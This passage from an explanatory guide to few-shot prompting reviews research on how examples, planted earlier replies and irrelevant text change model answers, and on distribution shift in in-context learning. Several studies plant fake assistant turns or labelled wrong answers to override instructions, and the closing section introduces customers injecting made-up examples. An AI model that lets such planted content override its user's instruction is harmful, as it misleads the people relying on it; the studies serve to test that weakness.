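average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Gains and losses cancel in the average change but not in the instability, which uses absolute values. In the illustration, the average change is zero and the instability is 20 points.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed irrelevant text, usually 10,000 tokens of made-up words, before benchmark questions and measured changes in average accuracy and instability on individual questions. Each model answered every question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, and the researchers subtracted the instability that ordinary randomness would produce. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU-Pro,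 a set of hard multiple-choice questions, its instability was 2.4 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 10.0 points. Grok 4.20, run without reasoning, changed by only 0.1 points overall on MMLU-Pro, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21.4 points.

These figures don't directly measure the effect of reordering or replacing examples, because made-up words are not demonstrations. One variant came closer by using 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark, along with the model's answers. This made GPT-5.4 more unstable than made-up words, random tokens or web pages did, though even 10 tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect.

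The affected questions were hard to predict. Changes in one model barely correlated with changes in another, so a list of fragile questions for GPT-5.5 would help little with Grok. Reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4.

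A prompt's author can check for hidden changes by running two orderings of the examples on the same inputs and comparing the answers one by one. Running one ordering twice shows how many differences arise from randomness alone.

### What developers recommend

AI companies have given different advice about examples. In 2025, Google recommended always including a few in prompts for its Gemini models, and Anthropic suggested three to five varied and relevant ones for Claude. OpenAI advised users of its reasoning models to try a prompt without examples first, and to add some if needed.

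OpenAI's advice fits the evidence for models that already do a task well, since examples add little and worked solutions may interfere. Google's advice suits weaker models and unusual formats, where a single example can turn unusable answers into good ones. Work by Qiu and colleagues gives some support to Anthropic's emphasis on variety. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 96.9% on film reviews with half of its examples edited, but 66.0% with all of them edited.

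No fixed number of examples, whether three, five or eight, was best for every model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) likewise notes that adding examples does not reliably help, particularly in smaller models. A prompt author can find a suitable number by testing the prompt on the same inputs, first without examples and then with several random sets of each size. With only one set of each size, the author couldn't tell whether a score came from the number of examples or from the particular ones chosen. Reading some of the raw answers will also show whether the parser handles them correctly.

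## When examples and written instructions disagree

Many prompts contain both examples and a written instruction, and the two can come to conflict by accident. Suppose the company with the support inbox rewrites its instruction to label every payment problem "urgent", but leaves in three old examples that label calm payment questions "normal". The next calm payment question would be "urgent" under the instruction but "normal" going by the examples.

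The same conflict can build up in a chat, because a model's earlier replies stay in the prompt and work as examples of how to reply. If the user asks for Russian and the model replies once in French, that reply becomes an example that conflicts with the user's instruction.

### Fifty replies against one instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how many contrary replies it takes before a model drops an instruction. Each test began with a user message that asked for one behavior in every answer, such as replying "USA". The researchers then wrote both sides of the next 1 to 50 exchanges, with the assistant always doing something else, such as replying "EU". Finally, the model wrote its own answer to a new question.

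In five conditions, the instruction and the contrary replies each used a fixed phrase. One condition paired "USA" with "EU". The other four paired "I love being helpful" with "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" with "The earth is flat", using each pair in both directions. In eight more conditions, the model had to write a full response: translate the question into Russian or French, write code in JavaScript or Python, adopt a casual or formal persona, or say that it likes or dislikes being helpful.

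The researchers tested each of 13 models in every condition with 12 different numbers of contrary replies, using 35 sets of questions at each number. An answer scored 1 if it followed the instruction and 0 if it followed the earlier replies. Fixed phrases had to match exactly. For full responses, software identified the human or programming language, and another language model judged personas and preferences.

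The table gives the average percentage of answers that followed the instruction. The "half" columns give the number of contrary replies at which that percentage first fell to 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Half | Full response | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
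| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 or 17 | 1 or 2 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| Average | 27 | | 43 | |

(The paper gives two different fixed-phrase results for GPT-5.2 and does not explain the difference.)

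The averages depend on which numbers of replies the researchers chose to test. Half of the 12 numbers were eight or fewer, so an average over every number from 1 to 50 would be lower for most models. The range, from 1% to 99%, is more informative. It has little to do with general ability, since scores on a hard science test and an instruction-following test did not significantly predict fixed-phrase results. For full responses, the link with the instruction-following test was stronger but just short of statistical significance.

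Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta's training methods or chat format may explain why the two Llama models held out so well, but the cause is unclear. They also compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised its average from 4% to 11% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% for full responses. A later stage of reinforcement learning produced no further increase.

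As with flipped labels, the model's prior affects how quickly the examples override the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 49% of the time overall, but the rate was 87% when it was told to give a true statement or say "I love being helpful", and only 6% when it was told to do the reverse. In the second case, the model's training and the earlier replies both favored the opposite of what the instruction required.

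Few models showed such a large gap. The average gap was 12 points, and eight of the 13 models had a gap of 4 points or less in either direction. With full responses, Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike of helpfulness 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking for it.

### Why full responses held up better

Full responses differ from fixed phrases in at least two ways. The model has to engage with the question, and its answers vary from turn to turn. To separate these, Camassa and Shiller ran follow-up tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces a one-word answer. The contrary replies were always "economics". In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the contrary replies were about geography,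 or the reverse.

| Average share following the instruction (%) | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Classify the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Random facts about animals | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Random facts about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |
| Original full responses | 38 | 57 | 70 |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, the instruction was nearly as fragile with classification as with a fixed phrase, but with random facts it held up at least as well as with the original full responses. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output, rather than engagement with the question, protects the instruction. Copying is a likely mechanism, since identical one-word replies are an easy pattern to continue. Small base models likewise repeated a label when every example shared it.

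Llama 3.3 does not fit this explanation, since it did much better with fixed phrases than with random facts. The random facts were also longer than the one-word answers, so the test does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of length. A test that used the same long paragraph, word for word, in every reply would separate them.

If the conclusion holds, classification tasks with one-word labels are among the riskiest places for a stray example to contradict an instruction. However, ordinary classification prompts usually include examples with different labels, and none of these tests varied the labels in the replies that contradicted the instruction.

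### Reasoning, and forecasts by the models themselves

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2's scores rose to 64% for fixed phrases and 92% for full responses, while Hermes-4 70B's rose from 2% to 68% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% for full responses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a larger benefit on long tasks in which researchers planted errors in the model's history. Without reasoning, models made more mistakes as the share of planted errors grew, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

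Hermes-4's written reasoning shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction in different ways. In one case, it plainly failed: it wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were a mistake and that the response should be "USA", but still answered "EU". In another case, after 43 French translations, it wrote that the user had probably meant French all along and that the request for Russian was an error. This was a judgment about what the user wanted, although probably a wrong one.

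A model's forecast of whether it will follow the examples or the instruction is not a dependable guide to what it will do. In the fixed-phrase conditions, Camassa and Shiller asked for a forecast just before the final question. The forecasts were right 83.5% of the time, but always forecasting "I will follow the earlier replies" would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 forecast that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but did so in 93%. Asking for a forecast also changed behavior: the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2.

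The newest of the 13 models came out in early 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun on later ones.

### Past conduct and labeled examples

Camassa and Shiller put the contrary behavior in the model's own turns in the chat, whereas the writer of an ordinary few-shot prompt presents the examples as examples. A model might continue the pattern because it has learned a rule from it, or because its training favors consistency with what it appears to have said before.

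What appears to be a model's own earlier reply influences it strongly, but not always more than a suggestion from the user. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared the two in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On controversial questions, the models reversed their usual position 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, 18% when it came from the user, and less than 5% when neither was present. But wrong solutions to coding problems lowered accuracy by 45% on average when the user suggested them and by 36% when they appeared as earlier replies. On spatial puzzles, the two effects were about equal (39% and 37%).

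Models seldom flag a planted reply as not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as a liking for independent video games. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these replies as foreign, depending on how the researchers had inserted the text, and it never flagged unaltered text. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a turn and simply asked models to continue the conversation. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change, and they rarely did.

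Telling the model that some replies are planted may help. In a notice to six models, Camassa and Shiller said they would set the assistant's replies for a while, after which the model should follow the instruction. In the "USA" test, the notice raised instruction-following in five of the six models, most of all in Gemma-3 12B (from 14% to 54%). But the notice also repeated the instruction, which could account for some of the gain. In the sixth model, Llama 3.3, instruction-following fell from 100% to 52%. They attribute this to noise, but with 15 trials at each of many lengths, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

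#### What the word "Example" changes

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a label directly. They added a sentence giving a wrong answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option. They kept the sentence the same and changed the label, the word in front of it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave that wrong answer, next to the model's accuracy without the sentence.

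| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 74.8 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4 | 85.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |

With the label "Reference:", GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer 80.2% of the time. Nesting that label under "Example:", so that the sentence began "Example: [Reference:", lowered the figure to 28.2%.

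The test shows that models discount the sentence "Example: The answer is (B)", not that they discount anything marked as an example. This sentence illustrates what an answer looks like, so a careful reader has no reason to take it as the answer to the current question. It also has no input of its own and appears only once, so there is no pattern to learn.

The effect has other limits. When Zhu and colleagues included the wrong answer in a short passage, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39% of the time under "Instruction:" and 23% under "Example:". On arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer, it never adopted a wrong earlier solution.

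Correct examples can work better when they are presented as earlier chat exchanges than when they are written into the prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested both formats on four small models, using two solved science questions as examples. Writing the examples into the prompt lowered the accuracy of three models. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88% to 37% with one wording. When the same examples were presented as earlier exchanges, its accuracy was 90%, and the other two models no longer lost accuracy either.

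None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would give the model the same instruction and the same 50 contrary answers, once as its own earlier replies and once as labeled examples in a single message. The existing evidence suggests that the presentation matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect Camassa and Shiller found would carry over to an ordinary few-shot prompt.

#### A single sentence can be enough

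A single piece of contrary evidence can undo an instruction, even if it doesn't look like past conduct. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

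Next, they placed a sentence between the instruction and the test. A sentence that used "letter" the new way, like "The letter eats crumbs", changed almost nothing. An ordinary sentence, "The mouse eats crumbs", made "mouse" the preferred completion again. When they reversed the instruction so that "mouse" meant "letter", the sentence about the letter eating crumbs implied the opposite substitution and also reversed the model's preference. The added sentences had little effect without a redefinition, so word repetition alone is unlikely to explain the reversals.

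It is less clear whether these reversals count as disobedience. The instruction was about how to *interpret* a word, but the test measured which word the model would *write*. A model could read "letter" as "mouse" and still write "mouse" for the animal. The researchers also tried telling the model to change only its interpretation of the words, not its own use of them, and they report the same general pattern. With that wording, a model that returns to the usual word is following the instruction. The study covers only one model, but it shows that a later sentence can change the effect of an instruction without mentioning the instruction.

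Examples can draw a model away from a stated rule even when they are all correct. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt then showed three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the models had to complete "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly favored the copy, eight strongly favored the correct form, and three were in between. Model size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. A prompt's author may therefore think the examples conflict with the rule when the model is only copying the nearest example.

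### Which one should the model follow?

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by the authority of their source, such as OpenAI, the developer or the user. This ranking helps when a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's examples, but not when the same person wrote both the instruction and the examples.

When examples and instructions disagree, the better guide is whichever is more likely to reflect what the author wants. If the instruction is vague, the examples are usually the better guide. Three summaries of about a dozen words each hardly conflict with "Keep it short", because they show what "short" means. Anthropic's *Multishot prompting* recommends examples partly to reduce misinterpretation of instructions. A specific instruction deserves more weight, especially if the author wrote it to correct the behavior in the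 examples. For instance, an author who writes "Mark payment problems urgent, even if earlier labels say otherwise" wants the instruction to override those labels.

The number of contrary examples is a poor guide by itself, because the examples may share one cause. Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 that an instruction matches what its author wants, and a contrary example is ten times as likely if the instruction is wrong. One such example cuts the odds to 5 to 1. Three independent ones would make them 20 to 1 against the instruction. But if the author pasted all three from an old version of the prompt, they count as one piece of evidence and the odds stay at 5 to 1. Models generally respond to the count, as the accumulation laws describe, and a prompt rarely indicates whether its examples are independent.

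A model's own earlier replies are even weaker evidence, because the user didn't write them. At most, they show that the user didn't complain. In the tests by Camassa and Shiller, the user asked up to 50 further questions without objecting, which a human assistant might reasonably take as acceptance. But the instruction explicitly covered "each one of my questions in this conversation", and a user who sends questions automatically may not be reading the replies. Following the instruction seems the better default here, because a model that treats its own mistakes as guidance will keep repeating them.

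When the stakes are high and someone is available to answer, the model should point out the conflict, but models rarely do. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions about, for example, how to format a file or which tool to use first. In the basic two-way conflicts, a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. A prompt's author therefore can't conclude from the lack of a warning that the prompt is consistent.

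The same study suggests that part of the apparent effect of examples comes from position. Laddha and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, running most models with reasoning both off and on. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, 16 of the 26 combinations followed the later one more often. Camassa and Shiller always gave the instruction at the start, so each added reply both strengthened the pattern and pushed the instruction further back. A control with the same number of neutral exchanges, or with the instruction repeated at the end, would have separated the two effects.

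The safest approach for a prompt writer is to remove the conflict. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* advises checking that examples match the behavior one wants to encourage, and this check is worth repeating whenever the instruction changes. In a chat that has gone wrong, deleting the bad replies or starting a new session removes the conflicting examples, while adding a correction at the end leaves them in place.

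If the examples have to stay, the author can test which part of the prompt determines the result. For the support inbox, the author would run a set of new calm payment messages three times, with the instruction alone, with the old examples alone, and with both. If the third set of labels matches the second, the new instruction is having no effect.

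## When new inputs differ from the examples

A prompt whose instruction and examples agree can still fail on a message unlike any of its examples. Suppose every example in the support prompt is a short English message, and then a customer writes two pages in Portuguese. This is an input shift, in which the model has learned the task but the new input doesn't resemble the examples. A task shift occurs when the mapping from inputs to labels resembles nothing in the model's pretraining, as may happen if the company sorts messages by an in-house code that no outsider has seen. In that case, a new message may still look just like the examples.

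### Examples from a single template

A small model did worse on unfamiliar question types after seeing 16 examples of another type. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, tested Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 1 billion weights, on 5,760 questions about compass directions. A typical question asks which direction a lake is from someone walking south along its east shore. The answer is west, the opposite of the named shore.

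Four of the six question templates (the lake, the lake with an about-turn, a bandstand in a park, and a road) follow this "opposite" rule. In the other two, the question is which direction the sea is from the shore of an island, so the answer is the same direction as the shore.

Without examples, the model answered 7.35% of the questions from the last five templates correctly. With 16 lake examples it answered 3.75% correctly, and with 400 it answered 12.79%, about the 12.5% expected from guessing randomly among eight directions. The score with 400 examples shows no skill, because the model answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions, and a program that always answered "south" would do about as well.

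The 16 examples evidently didn't teach the model even the lake rule, although Andreakis and colleagues say it learned the rule and misapplied it to templates that reverse it. Only the island templates reverse the rule, so a model that had learned it would get the other three templates right and score 60%. Fine-tuning on lake questions did produce nearly this pattern, with the model scoring 58.73% overall and 0% on the island templates. The 16 examples seem more likely to have interfered with a model that couldn't do the task than to have taught it a rule that it applied too broadly.

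The study's ten other setups are more informative about input shift. In six, the researchers left some kind of question out of the examples and tested the model on it, while in the other four they left nothing out. The table gives accuracy in percent for these ten and the lake-only setup.

| Left out of the examples | No examples | 16 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (four setups) | 4.4 to 7.0 | 5.7 to 12.0 | 18.1 to 21.4 |
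| Five templates | 7.4 | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| Three templates | 8.3 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| The road template | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| One of the eight answers | 4.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Two verbs, such as "unicycling" | 5.4 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| Questions starting "She is" | 7.4 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Two directions in the question | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

With 400 examples, every setup that left nothing out of the examples did better than every setup that left something out. Accuracy was about half as high when the examples left out "She is", even though the pronoun has no bearing on where a lake is. A model that had mastered the task from its examples might well ignore a new pronoun, but the best score in the table is only 21.4%, so these results can't show whether it would.

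### Ignoring, using and copying similar examples

Larger models can make good use of an example that resembles the new input, but this depends on their training. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to use examples. In each training step, the model gets up to five solved examples and has to produce the output for a new input.

The researchers trained four open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. They tested each on general text and on text from a specialized field such as law or religion, for 32 combinations. They varied how closely the training examples resembled the sentence to be translated.

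Random training examples were rarely useful for the sentence being translated, and the models learned to ignore them. In almost all 32 combinations, translations barely improved when the prompt contained a close match. With a close match, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without examples.

Training on the most similar examples had the opposite effect. The models used close matches well, but in most settings their translations were weaker when the prompt contained none. A mixture of random sets, similar sets, and sets with one similar sentence among random ones worked best across the whole range. With this mixture, the models had to learn when an example was relevant.

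Good use of an example can produce the same output as blind copying. To distinguish them, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the new sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that every sentence had the wrong one. A model guided by similarity should produce the translation now paired with the paraphrase, while one that copies without regard to relevance may produce any of the others. Models trained on similar examples scored higher on this copying test than the other models.

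The test has a flaw. The correct translation is still in the prompt, paired with another sentence, so a model that ignored the examples and translated well would also appear to copy. But this should raise the scores of the models trained on random examples, which rely most on their own knowledge, so the real difference may be larger than measured. Ordinary prompts don't have all their outputs shuffled, and the researchers treat the test as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models copy in ordinary use.

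Training on similar examples did not hurt performance on database queries when close matches were missing. Malu and colleagues attribute this to the small pool of examples, in which even the closest match was often not very similar.

People who use a commercial model usually can't find out how it learned to use examples, but they can test how it uses them. They can run the same inputs with random examples, then again with one close match added. If the outputs don't change, the model either ignores examples or didn't need the close match. They can also test close matches whose correct answer differs from that of the new input, such as "You charged me twice" and "You charged me twice, but I've had the refund, thanks". A model that copies the first message's label will mark both urgent. This test matters most for systems that automatically fetch the nearest examples for each message, since those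 are the examples the model is most likely to copy.

### Recorded demonstrations and incidental details

Agents, which are models that operate software, can also learn from demonstrations. A recording of a person doing a task contains more incidental detail, such as where the person clicked and which color they picked, than a labeled sentence does. The agent has to work out which details are part of the procedure and which were specific to that occasion.

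Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks. Forty-two had precise descriptions and 43 had vague ones, such as a request to make a slide look more professional. The agent tried each task three times and passed it if it succeeded at least twice.

| Form of the demonstration | Vague tasks passed | Precise tasks passed |
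|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | 86 to 88% in every form |
| Plain list of actions | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | |
| Actions grouped under named subgoals | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | |

Demonstrations helped when the agent didn't know a step it needed. When asked to add contact details to a slide with no body text area, it usually tried to write in the missing area, and it succeeded once in three attempts. With a recording that showed how to insert a text box, it succeeded every time. The improvement from no demonstration to grouped actions was statistically significant. Xing and colleagues recommend grouped actions over plain lists, but the results for the two formats differed by two tasks, so that comparison needs a larger test.

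On two of the precise tasks, the demonstrations contained coordinates or colors that didn't match the task. The agent succeeded in all three attempts when it had only the written description, but in none when it also had a demonstration. This was true for all four demonstration formats, including one that marked task-specific values as parameters to be replaced. The agent probably reused the recorded values.

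Two recordings with different colors and positions would show that these details can vary, just as separating examples rule out a rival rule. The researchers didn't test this. Their results also cover only one model and one program, and current agents may be better at ignoring such details.

### Accuracy as the inputs drift

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, measured accuracy at five distances from the examples, showing how it changes between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a route leads through a maze.

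A random process generated the inputs for each task. The study changed the probabilities in this process to make the test inputs differ from the examples. The largest change in probability was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. The inputs used as little natural language as possible so that the models had to learn from the examples. The study also deliberately mislabeled 5% of the items, so a model that has truly learned a task can score only 95%.

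More examples generally raised accuracy, and 50 to 100 gave the best average results. Drift lowered accuracy for each of the main types of prompt. The average loss was 0.4 with examples alone, 0.5 with automatically improved instructions and 1.4 with step-by-step reasoning. These figures appear to be percentage points per step from one distance to the next, which would make the loss over four steps about 2 points with examples alone and 6 with reasoning. GPT-4o with reasoning lost the most, about 11 points.

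These averages may understate the effect of drift. Eight of the nine tasks were yes-or-no questions, and average accuracy for most prompts was between about 40% and 60%, so it often had little room to fall. But part of the accuracy lost with reasoning prompts may have come from badly formatted answers, which counted as errors. When de Wynter set formatting errors aside, it was hard to see that reasoning prompts were more sensitive to drift.

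De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. This conclusion uses a strict definition that requires a learner to keep its error low on inputs from any distribution, whereas learning theory usually evaluates a learner on the distribution its examples came from. Conventional methods such as decision trees would mostly fail the stricter standard too, because they also got worse as inputs drifted from the examples on every task the study tried them on except counting zeros.

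The most useful result for people who write prompts may be that success on one task was poor evidence of success on a related one. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but 63% for checking a route through a maze, although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can do both. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 and excluded reasoning models, which might do considerably better.

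### When the task itself is new

The small models that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts missing from their training text. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in a GPT-2 model trained on mathematical functions. When given examples of an unfamiliar kind of function, the model tended to fit them with a function of a kind it had trained on.

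Other models do go beyond their training tasks if those tasks are varied enough. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers trained on linear functions with ten inputs. Each function multiplies its inputs by ten weights and adds the results, so one can picture a task as an arrow from the center of a ten-dimensional sphere to its surface. The models trained only on tasks whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and were then tested on tasks from the whole sphere, with up to 50 examples in the prompt.

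Below an angle of about 120 degrees, the models did well on the kind of task they had trained on and worse on others. Above that angle, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those pointing almost directly away from the center of the training region. With noise in the examples, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

The missing region is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a cap of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. These models filled a small gap in a broad range of tasks, which is a much smaller achievement than learning an entirely new kind of task from examples.

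The result is nevertheless hard to reconcile with a strict Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian predictor trained on part of the sphere assigns zero prior probability to tasks outside it, so it could never choose one. The transformers that succeeded outside the training region were therefore not behaving as ideal Bayesian predictors. Specialization also had a benefit. Goddard and colleagues found that when the task was familiar and the examples were few, the narrowly trained models were more accurate than ordinary least squares, a standard way to fit a linear function.

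#### A bound on the error

Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, give a limit on how much a change in the mix of tasks can hurt:

error in use ≤ R × error on the pretraining mix

R is the largest ratio, across all tasks, of a task's share in use to its share in pretraining. For tasks that vary continuously, such as arrows on a sphere, R uses densities instead of shares. Average error in use is the sum of each task's error times its share in use. Since that share is never more than R times the task's share in pretraining, the average error in use is never more than R times the average error on the pretraining mix.

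Suppose a task makes up 1% of pretraining but 50% of use. R is then at least 50, and the bound is at least 50 times as loose as it would be without a shift. If R is 50 and the average error on the pretraining mix is 0.5%, the bound allows an error of up to 25% in use. The error reaches this worst case if all the model's mistakes fall on that task, because the model then gets the task wrong half the time and the task makes up half of use. If the model makes mistakes equally often on every task, the error in use stays at 0.5%. For a task that was absent from pretraining, R is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

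This bound doesn't depend on how many examples the prompt contains. A separate theorem in the paper does, but it assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor. Its limit on the remaining uncertainty about the task includes the term

constant × log(1 / share of the task in pretraining) / number of examples

Because this term grows only with the logarithm of a task's rarity, rare tasks need relatively few extra examples. A task that makes up one millionth of pretraining needs only twice as many examples as one that makes up one thousandth to bring the term down to the same size. If the task had no share in pretraining, however, some error may remain no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

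The theory suggests that developers should include many unusual tasks in pretraining. In Azizian and Hasan's experiments with linear functions, transformers trained this way did better on tasks far from the usual ones. The advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks, because unusual tasks are harder to generalize from.

#### Measuring alignment

A model can benefit from pretraining on related tasks as well as on the task itself. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer that learns linear functions from examples. One part of the formula measures how badly the pretraining tasks match the test tasks.

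A simpler measure that conveys the idea is the ratio of variation in the test tasks to variation in the pretraining tasks, averaged over the directions in which tasks can vary. A higher average means a worse match. For example, suppose the pretraining tasks have a variation of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Test tasks with the same variation give (9/9 + 1/1) / 2 = 1. If the test tasks instead have a variation of 1 in the first direction and 9 in the second, the result is (1/9 + 9/1) / 2, or about 4.6.

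The full measure also accounts for how much the model can learn from limited data. Letey and colleagues tested both measures on a two-layer transformer, which is closer to a real language model than their simplified model is. The rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99 for the full measure and 0.96 for the simple one.

Pretraining on a larger number of distinct tasks lowered the error when the test tasks matched the pretraining tasks well, but could raise it when the match was poor. Pretraining on the same mix of tasks as the test was not always best. When few distinct tasks were available, concentrating on the directions that mattered most could work better than learning every direction weakly.

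#### How far the theory carries over

All the evidence above about new tasks comes from models trained on synthetic data, mostly small transformers that predict numbers, and the exact error formula applies to a simplified linear transformer. In these settings, researchers can calculate the distance between two tasks and each task's share of the pretraining data. Nobody can do that for a commercial language model and a company's in-house code, so an author can't calculate R for a prompt.

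The broad lesson that examples work better for tasks close to what a model has practiced probably carries over, but the particular thresholds, such as 120 degrees, don't. A new text task is rarely new in every respect. For example, the language models that identified the writers of private messages had presumably seen many texts about who wrote what. An in-house code might likewise combine familiar distinctions, such as product and severity, under unfamiliar names. Naming those distinctions in the instruction could help.

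### Testing how far a prompt reaches

A test on randomly chosen messages can hide an input shift completely. If 2% of messages are in Portuguese, a prompt that gets half of them wrong and 96% of the others right still scores 95%. To find such failures, the author has to hold out whole kinds of input:

1. List the kinds of input the prompt may meet, by language, length, topic and source, including rare ones where a mistake would be costly.
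2. Collect about 200 labeled messages of one kind, such as Portuguese ones, to use only for testing.
3. Run them with a prompt that has no Portuguese examples, then with one in which a few Portuguese examples replace English ones. Keep the number of examples and the balance of labels the same. The difference in accuracy estimates the cost of leaving that kind out.
4. Run the same messages without any examples. If accuracy is higher, the English examples are doing harm.
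5. Repeat this for the other kinds, and look at the worst result as well as the average.

Using more test messages makes the score more precise. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 messages and 2 with 200. As in any comparison of prompts, several random sets of examples are also necessary.

The compass study shows how much the choice of test can matter. The model scored 100% after fine-tuning on a random selection of questions from every template, but 58.73% on unfamiliar templates after training on only one. A random test after the first kind of training would not have revealed how much lower the score could be on unfamiliar templates.

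If the model does badly on a kind of message held out of the prompt, the obvious remedy is to add examples of that kind, but the prompt's author then needs new messages to check whether this worked. If the model still fails with examples of every kind in the prompt, the task itself may be the problem. To find out whether a model can learn an in-house code, the author should test it on that code, because a good score on a public classification task is weak evidence that it can.

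## When other people can add or corrupt examples

Suppose the company with the support inbox stops choosing examples by hand and uses software that adds the past messages most similar to each new one to the prompt, along with the labels that staff gave them. Other people now write part of the specification. An employee may mislabel a message by accident, and a customer may deliberately send a message that contains made-up examples.

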